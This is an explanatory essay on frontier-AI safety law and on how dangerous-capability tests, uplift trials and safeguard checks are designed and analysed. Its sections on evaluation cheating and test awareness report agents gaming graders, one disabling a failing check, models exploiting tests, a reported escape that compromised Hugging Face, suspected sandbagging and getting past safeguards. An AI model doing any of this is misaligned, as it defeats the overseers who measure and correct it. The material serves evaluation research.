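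The main duties fall on developers of frontier models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a lab has to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must explain, among other things, how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". When it releases a new frontier model, it also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved.

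Under the statute, a lab may not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about whether it is following its framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation. If the framework promises an uplift study before each major release and the lab skips one, it has broken the law even if it openly admits this. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

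One million dollars is a small sum for a frontier lab. It is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with these duties, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Penalties for several violations would add up, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the sums are far smaller than the EU's.

A lab can change the promises in its framework. If a change is material, the lab must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore hold a lab to its current framework, but can't easily stop the lab from weakening it.

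New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and could matter more than the fines, because a state may never learn that a lab skipped a test unless someone checks inside the company.

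### When a lab or a court adopts a manual

SB 53 requires labs to explain how they incorporate standards and best practices, so some will cite the manuals. Whether that makes a manual binding depends on the wording. If a framework says only that the lab "considers" NIST's guidance, that promise is hard to break. A promise to follow AI 800-2 is stronger, but the draft lets evaluators choose the number of test runs, so a lab could run each test once and claim to have followed it. If the framework commits the lab to five runs of every test and the lab does one, the breach is obvious.

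This gives labs a reason to be vague. A lab that promises five test runs takes on a legal risk that a lab promising "appropriate" testing mostly avoids. The EU code counters this by requiring labs to define measurable risk tiers in advance. A lab that must already write these down for the AI Office might reuse them in California, though its lawyers may well advise against it.

SB 53 also provides a more direct way for some federal guidance to become binding. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules, if the document is at least roughly as strict. A lab that chooses this option and then doesn't follow the guidance breaks state law, even if the federal agency meant it only as advice.

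Courts could use a manual to judge a lab's conduct even if no law requires labs to follow it. If an AI agent broke out of a test and damaged another company's systems, that company could sue the lab for negligence. It could point to the guidance on control incidents that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026, which advises testers to limit agents' network access to a strict list of approved connections. If the lab hadn't done this, the court could treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful lab would do, although the guidance is expressly not legal advice. The company would also have to prove that the missing restriction caused the damage.

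Two lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the October practices to become the benchmark for judging whether an AI developer acted reasonably. They also expect the document's definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires, which could affect labs long before any case reaches a verdict. The guidance is less than two months old, but their prediction seems sensible because courts have few other official documents on the subject to consult.

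Following a manual wouldn't guarantee that a lab wins in court, either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Most tugs at the time didn't have them, but Judge Learned Hand decided that this was no excuse, since a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A lab that had only followed the Frontier Model Forum's issue brief, which largely records what the Forum's members already do, might be held liable for the same reason.

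### China's pass marks

GB/T 45654-2025, a Chinese national standard for the security of generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so in principle companies can ignore it. But since 2023 China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The standard covers the kind of testing that the assessment involves, so it is close to a requirement for a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China.

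The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 for companies preparing to file. Unlike the Western manuals, TC260-003 set numerical pass marks. A company had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. Human reviewers had to check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them and find at least 90% acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should. Reviewers also had to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable.

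Rules like these are easy to enforce because an official can compare a number with a threshold, but they suit some risks better than others. Many of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and people's personal rights, where an occasional bad answer may be tolerable. A model could reach the 90% mark while failing 100 of 1,000 questions, which would be disastrous if those failures were useful answers about building biological weapons.

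## Whether a test measures the risk it is meant to measure

A pass mark like China's 90% is useful only if the test measures the risk it is meant to measure. NIST's draft AI 800-2 focuses mainly on this question, as does the document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on it.

Suppose a lab gives a model 200 multiple-choice questions about virology to find out whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the questions measure textbook knowledge rather than the practical help the lab cares about, the test has low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk it claims to measure. The test could still have high internal validity, which means that the score is correct for this particular test and doesn't come from a mistake, such as a wrong answer key. External validity means that the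 result carries over to real conditions, where an amateur might ask vague questions and misread the answers.

Appendix 3 of the EU Code requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the Network points out. A test is reproducible if someone else can repeat it and get much the same result. The list doesn't name construct validity, but a lab that measured the wrong ability would struggle to show that its results carry over to the real world. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had already proposed these three qualities and a fourth for evaluations in the EU. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote these qualities in benchmarks and uplift studies.

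*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) ties validity to the claim that evaluators want to make, and asks them to state that claim explicitly before checking it. Calling a test valid or invalid in itself is therefore a bit misleading. The virology questions, for example, could be good evidence that a model knows virology but poor evidence that it makes amateurs dangerous.

### Choosing the test

Evaluators should first write down what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. The intended use affects almost every later step. A company choosing a chatbot may care most about average performance, while a lab looking for dangerous abilities usually cares about the most a model can do. The Princeton University researchers noted in their comments that NIST's draft lists measuring worst-case behaviour as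 an emerging practice.

The next step is to define the construct, the specific ability that the test should measure. The Network asks for a precise working definition, a note of what the definition leaves out, and separate measurement of any component skills. "Biology ability" is too vague to test, but an evaluator given "finding the mistake in a written lab protocol" can tell which questions belong in the test. If some questions include a blurry photograph, though, the test also measures how well the model reads images, and the model might answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to biology.

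Evaluators then have to justify their choice of benchmark. They should record whether it measures the construct directly, measures something related, or predicts a real outcome. If it only measures something related, the Network advises them to support the connection with expert knowledge and threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker might cause harm. It also recommends reading the test items by hand where possible.

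Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people build a working weapon, so nearly every benchmark for the most serious risks is a proxy. The argument connecting the benchmark to the risk therefore matters at least as much as the score.

A test must also be the right difficulty. A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the strongest models. If an older model scored 97% and a new one scores 98%, the lab learns almost nothing about how much more the new one can do. In safety testing, a low score on an easy test can be reassuring if the evaluators tried hard to get a high one, but after a near-perfect score the lab needs a harder test.

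A baseline, such as human experts' score on the same items, helps evaluators judge whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. The Network wants baselines themselves to be statistically sound, but they often aren't. *Position* (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations and found shortcomings in how researchers had produced them. A claim that a model "beats experts" may be based on a comparison with only a few people who had little incentive to do well.

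Contamination is another common problem. If test items leaked into a model's training data, the model may remember answers it couldn't have worked out, and its score will be too high. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping questions or answers private. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, but it will focus at first on models that handle images as well as text.

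Outsiders can't inspect private test items for mistakes. In late 2025, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) proposed a compromise in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, suggesting that evaluators publish data on a representative subset of tasks and keep the rest private.

### Running it and checking the marks

When evaluators compare models, they should always mark the answers in the same way. The Network is more flexible about the prompts and settings that produce the answers, since a prompt that suits one model may keep another from performing at its best. Changes to the test itself can also distort a comparison. The research group METR estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR retested models under the new set-up after it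 added tasks and moved to new software.

When a language model judges open-ended answers, the Network tells evaluators to compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample. Suppose a judge passes 680 of 1,000 answers, or 68%. Experts mark 100 of those answers and pass 60, while the judge passed 70 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate is therefore about 10 percentage points too high, and a better estimate for the full set is 58%. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques the Network mentions. The corrected figure is still uncertain because the experts marked only 100 answers. Evaluators should also check agreement answer by answer, because a judge that passes ten bad answers and fails ten good ones still gets the right total.

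The Network recommends small trial runs before the full test, partly to catch bugs, including some in the model's set-up. For example, a cloud provider may serve a compressed version of a model, which can perform worse than the original. Evaluators can check for this by comparing early results with the developer's own scores, although those may be wrong too.

The questions can also have bugs, such as missing files or wrong answer keys, and OpenAI reports that these are common enough that evaluators should routinely check for them. Refusals can also distort a score. If a model declines to answer 50 of the 200 virology questions and the grader counts those as wrong, the score partly measures the model's safeguards, and the lab would underestimate what someone could get out of the model by bypassing them. OpenAI wants reports to state how many samples refusals affected.

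Most of these problems don't show up in an average score, so evaluators need full logs. The Network asks them to keep every input and output, the judge's reasoning about each answer, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. They should also read transcripts, especially of failed runs and strange answers. Inspect, a free toolkit from AISI, makes some of this easier by keeping detailed logs, and a companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

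### How precise a score is

Both documents ask evaluators to report the uncertainty in a score. If a model answers 60% of 200 items correctly, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly twice that on either side, so it runs from about 53% to 67%. To get within 3 points either side, the evaluator would need about 1,000 items. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many.

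This causes trouble when labs compare models. Suppose an older model had scored 55% on a separate set of 200 similar items. The new model looks 5 points better, but the interval around that difference extends almost 10 points either side, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Giving both models the same items and comparing them item by item usually narrows the interval, but a small benchmark can still easily miss a real gain. The EU Code excuses a lab from outside testing partly on the grounds that its new model scores no higher than an older one, and a lab with a small enough benchmark could quite often find "no significant increase" even when the new model is better.

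The calculation also assumes that the 200 items are a random sample from a larger pool of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities a score might estimate: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on exactly these items, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the items of this kind that someone might have written.

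The difference affects how much repeated testing can help. A score varies partly because a model may answer the same question differently each time, and partly because the benchmark's authors could have picked other questions. Asking each question many times reduces only the first source of variation. Suppose that, in the example above, both sources contribute equally when the model answers each question once. The 95% intervals would then be roughly as follows.

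| Runs per item | Accuracy on these 200 items | Accuracy on all such items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 4.8 points | ± 6.8 points |
| 10 | ± 1.5 points | ± 5.0 points |

After running a model ten times on a 200-question benchmark, a lab knows very precisely how accurate the model is on those questions, but much less about its accuracy on similar questions outside the benchmark. This second figure, called generalized accuracy, is normally more relevant for dangerous abilities because an attacker won't stick to the benchmark's questions.

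Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They compared simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. The mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions about the data. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that some pairs of AI models differed significantly on the GPQA-Diamond questions but not on the wider pool of such questions. For those pairs, the data didn't show that one model was better at graduate-level science in general, though someone who read only the leaderboard might think so.

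The same method showed which questions were hard for the models. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder than biology or physics questions, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' scores. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels are wrong even for people. If the first explanation is right, it is a problem for safety testers, because they often ask experts which step of an attack would be hardest, and a step that stops most people won't necessarily stop a model.

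Averages can also hide the differences in consistency that the Princeton University researchers described. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. The models were more consistent from run to run on individual table questions than on individual logic questions, so repeated attempts would help more on the logic questions.

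Repeated runs cost money, especially with agents. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) partly addresses this with a statistical method that used five trials per task and closely tracked the results of 80. But better statistics can only make a score more precise, which doesn't help the lab if the test measures the wrong skill.

### Models that exploit flaws in the test

An AI agent may find a way to score well without doing what the test is supposed to measure. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call this "evaluation cheating" if it undermines the validity of the measurement. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model meant to cheat, which is sensible because evaluators usually can't tell.

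CAISI's old test logs were searched for two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, an agent gets information that gives away the answer, for instance by finding a walkthrough online during the test. This can happen even if the answer was never in the training data. In grader gaming, an agent satisfies the automatic scoring without completing the task. On one coding benchmark, a model disabled a failing check instead of fixing the underlying bug.

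On two well-known benchmarks, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, each type of successful cheating that CAISI found appeared in at most 0.3% of logs. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, the figure was 4.8%. These figures are lower bounds because the search could have missed cases. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones.

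Cheating can change a headline result much more than these percentages suggest. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, METR's human reviewers then read the transcripts and found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting the tests. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

The Network advises evaluators to disable internet access unless the task needs it, seal the test environment carefully and scan transcripts for cheating. Sealing the environment also helps protect outside systems. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a test and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CAISI adds that evaluators should state the rules clearly in the prompt and enforce them, for example by marking attempts that break them as failures.

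CAISI had made mistakes in the rules it wrote into its own prompts. Its Cybench prompts did not forbid models from looking up answers online. Its CVE-Bench prompts banned looking up any further details of the vulnerability, even though CAISI thought it reasonable to download the software's source code, as human researchers often do. CAISI changed both sets of prompts and decided to run its coding tests offline and to let agents in cyber tests install software and visit approved sites.

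Scanning for cheating is still difficult. CAISI used several language models as reviewers, deliberately made them oversensitive at first, and had people check what they flagged. The models became much more reliable once they were given the intended solutions. But publishing solutions also makes it easier for future models to learn them, so CAISI suggests that benchmark designers share them only on request.

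It can also be hard to decide what counts as cheating. In some CVE-Bench tasks, an agent had to take a server offline by exploiting a specific flaw, and some agents overwhelmed the server with data instead. That is clearly a failure if the evaluator wants to measure skill at exploiting software flaws, but it looks more like a success if the evaluator is worried about models taking servers offline. Similarly, blocking the internet makes the score cleaner, but real attackers have the internet, so a model may look less dangerous in the test than it would be in practice. Evaluators can only settle these cases by going back to what they said they wanted to measure, and they may need to report results under both sets of rules.

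### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This problem, known as evaluation awareness, threatens external validity because ordinary use mostly lacks the clues that reveal a test.

A model's awareness that it is being tested harms some tests more than others. In a capability test, it matters mainly if the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse than it could. A propensity test is meant to measure how a model behaves when it treats the situation as real, so good behaviour from a model that recognises the test may show only that it can identify what testers like to see.

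OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that shows how hard such results are to interpret. Apollo put GPT-5.5 in a situation where it understood that high scores might lead developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model did not appear to hold back, scoring 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a further task. But in 52% of samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In comparison samples without that situation, the figure was 0%.

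The good scores are evidence against sandbagging, but the gap between 52% and 0% suggests that the threatening set-up led the model to suspect a test. Apollo may have learned how GPT-5.5 behaves when it suspects a check for sandbagging, rather than how it behaves when it believes its abilities are at stake. Excluding the 52% of samples in which the model wrote that it suspected a test wouldn't solve this, because it may have suspected one in other samples without writing it down.

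The Network asks evaluators to report any awareness of being tested that a model expresses and to discuss how it might have affected the results. It warns that a model may be aware even if its output doesn't show it, and measuring unexpressed awareness is still an open research problem. The Network's document leaves out propensity tests, so its advice doesn't cover the tests whose results awareness probably distorts most.

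The EU Code's written requirements go further. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise both "under-elicitation", the failure to draw out a model's abilities, and deception by the model during tests. This is reasonable, but nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm that a lab has done it. Until someone does, evaluators need to see a model's reasoning to detect even openly expressed awareness that it is being tested. OpenAI says METR and Apollo have used such access in their evaluations of its models since GPT-5.

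### What is easy to score

Critics object that benchmarks favour abilities a computer can mark. The Network largely agrees, and warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards things that are easy to score and away from what they really want to know. The European Commission (2025) summarised more critical research, which concluded that many benchmarks fail to measure what they claim to, and that some of their creators never clearly defined what they meant to measure. The research also found that many benchmarks have commercial origins, and argued that designing a benchmark to impress customers may discourage self-criticism.

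In biology, it is easy to test whether a model knows a fact, but much harder to test whether it can keep a discouraged novice going through weeks of failed experiments. A lab could follow every step of AI 800-2 and learn a great deal about what a model knows but very little about how well it can help a novice. The problem may also get worse over time because developers often optimise models for the tests that evaluators use, as NFHA and its allies pointed out to NIST.

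NIST and the Network mainly respond by limiting what benchmarks are used for. According to Smith, NIST's draft recommends them for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable, and says they work less well when judgements are subjective, conditions change or people are involved. NIST also asks evaluators not to claim more than the benchmark covered. The Network wants evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate marking, and suggests using automated tests as a first screen or a baseline, with periodic human review.

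Using a benchmark as a screen makes sense if the harmful task requires the skill the benchmark measures. If nobody could make a particular weapon without advanced virology and the model doesn't know any, a low score rules out much of the risk. But if a novice could get the virology from a textbook and mainly needs help troubleshooting failed experiments, a model could score badly and still be dangerous. A lab that stopped testing after the low score would never run the uplift study that might have revealed the danger.

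## How hard testers must try: full ability, help to people and safeguards

A lab can also get a reassuringly low score if it doesn't try hard to bring out the model's full ability. Completing a hacking task in a test proves that a model can do it, but failing shows only that it couldn't with the prompt, tools and time it was given. Suppose testers ask a model to find a flaw in a program through a chat window, where it can't run the program. A criminal who gives the same model a working computer and leaves it running overnight may do much better. The result of a weak test is therefore a minimum, and a lab that treats it as the model's limit will underestimate the risk.

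### Getting a model's best performance

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting better performance out of a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines it as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, so that evaluators can measure them at the level that matters for their purpose. NIST's draft AI 800-2 calls it "performance optimisation". The right level is sometimes below the maximum. Someone testing a customer-service chatbot wants to see what ordinary customers will get, but someone testing for dangerous abilities usually wants to know the most that a determined person could get.

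The cheapest way to raise a model's score is to rewrite the prompt, perhaps using changes suggested by another language model. Testers can also let the model reason for longer before it answers, which generally helps but costs more. They can give it tools, such as a web browser or code editor, and scaffolding, the software that runs a model as an agent by passing it the results of each step and tracking its progress. They can also fine-tune it, which changes the model itself.

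The EU Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, and its Appendix 3 adds two minimums. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being assessed. They must also match the way the lab expects people to use the model. If a lab is considering putting a model inside a coding agent with access to a terminal, it must test the model with similar tools, even if it plans to sell a plain chatbot first. It must also consider the set-ups that people already use with similar models, unless it can rule them out for its own model.

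The code largely lets the lab decide who the likely misusers are. For the separate purpose of protecting models from theft, it describes an outside group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, but the elicitation standard has no such figures. A lab that assumes the misuser is a lone amateur with a free account can therefore meet the standard's minimum with much less work than one that assumes a well-funded group.

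This helps the lab less than it might seem, because the lab has to use state-of-the-art techniques whoever the attacker is. For the most serious harms, that strict rule seems better, because experts often share their prompts and scaffolding, which amateurs can copy. Testers may also have only a few weeks before release, while users may have the model for a year or more. The rule could still make tests unrealistic, since an amateur may not be much of a threat if only an expert with weeks of preparation can get a dangerous answer. It will sometimes lead a lab to add safeguards it didn't need.

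The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for testing with most risks and test methods. It also calls for enough computing power to do long runs and repeat tests, and for engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

To decide when to stop, testers can check whether extra effort is still raising the score. Say a model completes 10% of tasks on a small computing budget, and the testers then double the budget three times. If the success rate goes to 18%, 22% and 23%, they are probably close to the limit of that set-up. If it goes to 18%, 27% and 37%, the budget is still limiting the score, and they should report this alongside it. The Network calls this effect inference scaling, and refers evaluators to work by AISI in which larger budgets produced higher success rates on cyber tasks. The Network leaves open whether cheaper versions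 of a test count as good practice, which is awkward for outside testers, who often can't afford the expensive version.

### Keeping some questions back

Elicitation can also make a score too high. If testers try many prompts and keep the one with the best score, they are partly choosing the luckiest. Suppose a model would answer half the questions correctly in the long run with any of 20 prompts. If chance affected each prompt independently, the best of the 20 would score about 58% on average on a set of 147 questions, but that prompt would average only 50% on new questions.

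The Network describes tuning on the questions that produce the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets that don't overlap:

- 2 to 5 questions for exploring, where testers read the model's answers by hand and try things out
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the reported result, which testers don't look at until they have finished tuning

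They should also record each change they try, why they tried it and what it did to the score.

With 200 questions, a tester might use 3 for exploring and 147 for tuning, which leaves 50 for the final score. If the model gets about half of those 50 right, the 95% interval extends nearly 14 points either side of the score. Scoring the model on all 200 would halve that to about 7 points but reintroduce the bias that the split removes.

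The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions available for exploring and tuning usually matters more. A tester with 2,000 questions could tune on about 150 and report on the other 1,850, with an interval of just over 2 points either side. With only 200, tuning on 50 and reporting on 147 narrows the interval to about 8 points either side but leaves less material for finding a good prompt. In a test for dangerous abilities, I would usually worry more about a bad prompt, because it can hide most of what a model can do, whereas the lab can at least see from a wide interval that the true figure may be much higher.

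Uneven effort can distort comparisons between models, including the comparison a lab can use to be excused from outside testing under the EU Code. If a lab spent weeks tuning prompts for the older model and an afternoon on the new one, the scores could match even though the new model is more capable. Testers can fairly use a different prompt for each model only if they put similar effort into each prompt.

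### Counting attempts

A model with a 10% chance of completing a harmful task on each try has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of completing it at least once in ten tries, if the tries are independent. If a model has a 10% chance on each of 100 tasks, ten tries at each would complete about 65 of them. A model that always completes the same ten tasks and never the other 90 has the same 10% average, but more tries would not raise its total above ten. Testers therefore have to look at repeated runs task by task.

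Testers also have to decide how to combine the results of repeated tries. A common measure, pass@k, counts a task as completed if any of k tries succeeds. If a model succeeds on three tries out of ten, it scores 30% on average, passes under pass@10, and fails if the testers require a majority. The Network asks evaluators to choose the method that fits what they want to measure and report which one they used.

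Pass@k suits hacking better than biology. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, and can often try again easily. A novice with ten different laboratory protocols may not know which is right, and could need weeks to test each one. A high pass@10 score in biology may therefore overstate how much the model would help a novice working alone.

A short run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all ten tries, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that an attacker who gets ten tries has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, a lab would need to show that the success rate per try is below about 1%. That would take about 285 failures in a row, which may be practical for a short question but is much less so for a task that takes an agent hours.

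### Trials with people

Even a model's best score doesn't show how much the model would help someone. A correct answer helps little if the person could have found it with a search engine, and a model that can answer correctly may still explain the answer badly.

DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISSI in 2026, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale's research lead said the aim was partly to find out how much uplift a novice could get. But the benchmark tests only models, so it can only suggest where they might help. Measuring how much they help a novice requires an uplift study.

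Official guidance on uplift studies has only begun to appear. NIST's draft SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is open for comment until 22 February 2027 and may change after that. In the meantime, evaluators can use RAND's 2025 suggestions.

Researchers at RAND and several universities have since studied what goes wrong in practice. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025. The experts discussed 16 studies. Fifteen were randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign people to groups by chance. Six of the 16 were mainly about biology. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

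That is often too few. Imagine a trial with 50 people in each group, in which 10 succeed without the model and 18 succeed with it. The success rates are 20% and 36%, so the uplift is 16 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 50) ≈ 0.088,

or nearly 9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 33. The model may have made no difference, or it may have more than doubled the success rate. A lab can't use this trial to show that the model is dangerous, and it certainly can't use it to show that the model is safe.

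To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 16 points, the lab would need about 120 people in each group. Gains are harder to detect when success is rare. If the model raised the success rate from 1% to 3%, it would triple the number of successful attackers, but a trial would need more than 750 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the increase. Only three of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants in total.

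It would help if labs decided in advance how much uplift is too much. If the limit were 25 points, the trial above would not rule out uplift beyond it, because the interval reaches 33. A lab that checked only for statistical significance might report "no significant uplift" without investigating further.

One of the paper's authors, Shen Zhou Hong, also led a laboratory trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. About half could use language models and the rest had only the internet. They attempted a series of tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the other group, which was not a significant difference. But the group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other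 group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The result is good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, at least for novices working under those conditions. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because so few people in either group completed the sequence that even a doubling of the success rate would have been hard to detect.

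Anthropic had reported a more worrying result that May, from a much smaller trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The two findings are compatible, since a model could be much better at improving a written plan than at getting a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. They show how much the answer depends on the task researchers choose. Labs have released far more capable models since both trials.

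### What can go wrong in a trial

Some of the problems that Paskov and colleagues describe are familiar from medicine and economics. Most studies recruited whoever was convenient, through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. Students who answer an advertisement may be less persistent or better educated than terrorists.

Other problems get worse when the treatment is an AI model. The control group has to show what people could do without the model, but many everyday tools now have AI built in. If a quarter of the control group in the example above secretly used an equally good model, the group's success rate would rise from 20% to about 24%, and the measured uplift would fall from 16 points to 12. Researchers can block AI tools more strictly, but then the control group may work under conditions that no real attacker faces.

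Participants also differ in how well they use AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot may give up after one bad answer, so trials, like benchmarks, can suffer from weak elicitation. Training everyone beforehand helps, and the paper lists "leveling AI literacy" as one solution. But the right amount of training depends on whom the lab is worried about, and ordinary people are getting better at using AI anyway.

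Paskov and colleagues identify a problem specific to language models. The company may update the model or its safety filters during a study, so participants in March and May are effectively testing different products. Researchers can avoid this if the company gives them a fixed version, but the longer the study runs, the more likely it is that the lab will have replaced that version by the time they publish.

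People in a trial also usually know which group they are in. Those without the model may be disappointed and try less hard, which would exaggerate the uplift, while those with it may trust it too much. Researchers can't easily give the control group a placebo, as medical trials do, because a fake chatbot wouldn't fool anyone for long.

Outsiders may never hear about some of these problems. The experts didn't expect three of the 16 studies to be published, because of security or commercial concerns. Labs that do publish results often leave out important details for safety reasons, and Paskov and colleagues give Anthropic as an example. This is reasonable when the details would help an attacker, but it makes it hard for readers to judge whether the control group was fair. Paskov and colleagues suggest information security frameworks as part of the solution. They also had trouble getting information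 from companies, as only one of their 16 interviewees worked at an AI company.

### Why testers reduce the safeguards

Because refusals can hide a dangerous ability, testers generally want a version of the model that doesn't refuse. For example, two models might each give useful answers to 4% of a set of dangerous questions. The first has no safeguards and can't answer the rest, while the second could answer 80% of the questions but refuses 95% of the time. A lab that tested only the finished products would treat them as equally safe, but if someone found a way around the safeguards, the second model could give 20 times as many useful answers as the first.

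This is a realistic possibility, since AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Someone might also steal the model and remove its safeguards, or the lab might loosen them later because customers complain about refusals. The lab can judge how important it is to keep the safeguards in place if it already knows what the model can do without them.

The EU Code therefore requires labs to give their evaluation teams access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures, such as a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse harmful requests. Outside testers should get adequate access too. The Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. Evaluators who tried to get around the safeguards should also document their attempts and the effects.

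A helpful-only model differs slightly from the product the public will use, and the extra training could make it slightly better or worse at other things. A lab can check for this by giving both versions the same harmless questions from the same field as the dangerous ones. If the helpful-only version does noticeably worse, its score on the dangerous questions is probably too low.

Labs then have to test the safeguards separately. The EU Code ties the depth of these tests to how much the lab relies on the safeguards. Light testing may be enough if the model is too weak to be dangerous even without them. But a lab that has found a serious ability, and plans to release the model only because it expects its filters to block misuse, has to test those filters much more thoroughly, including against people trying to defeat them.

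The code also requires labs to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The last of these is easy to neglect. A model's basic abilities stay much the same after release unless someone changes the model or its tools, but attackers keep learning about its safeguards, so a filter that held up for two weeks of testing may not hold up for a year.

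Testers of safeguards also have to judge which requests a model should refuse. In the DualChem tests, models often identified that a question could have harmful uses but answered it anyway. That isn't necessarily a failure, because chemists ask such questions for good reasons. But Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and they found no such pattern, FedScoop reported.

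### What eight developers reported

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with what the EU Code asks for. It looked at one model from each. Three developers described their methods, and the institute marked the other five "Not Mentioned".

| Developer and model | Repeated attempts | Tools and scaffolding | Version with reduced safeguards |
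|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 tries on long virology questions | In tests on weapons and hacking | In tests on weapons |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 tries on hacking tasks | Tools in hacking tests; scaffolding "where relevant" | Yes, but tests not specified |
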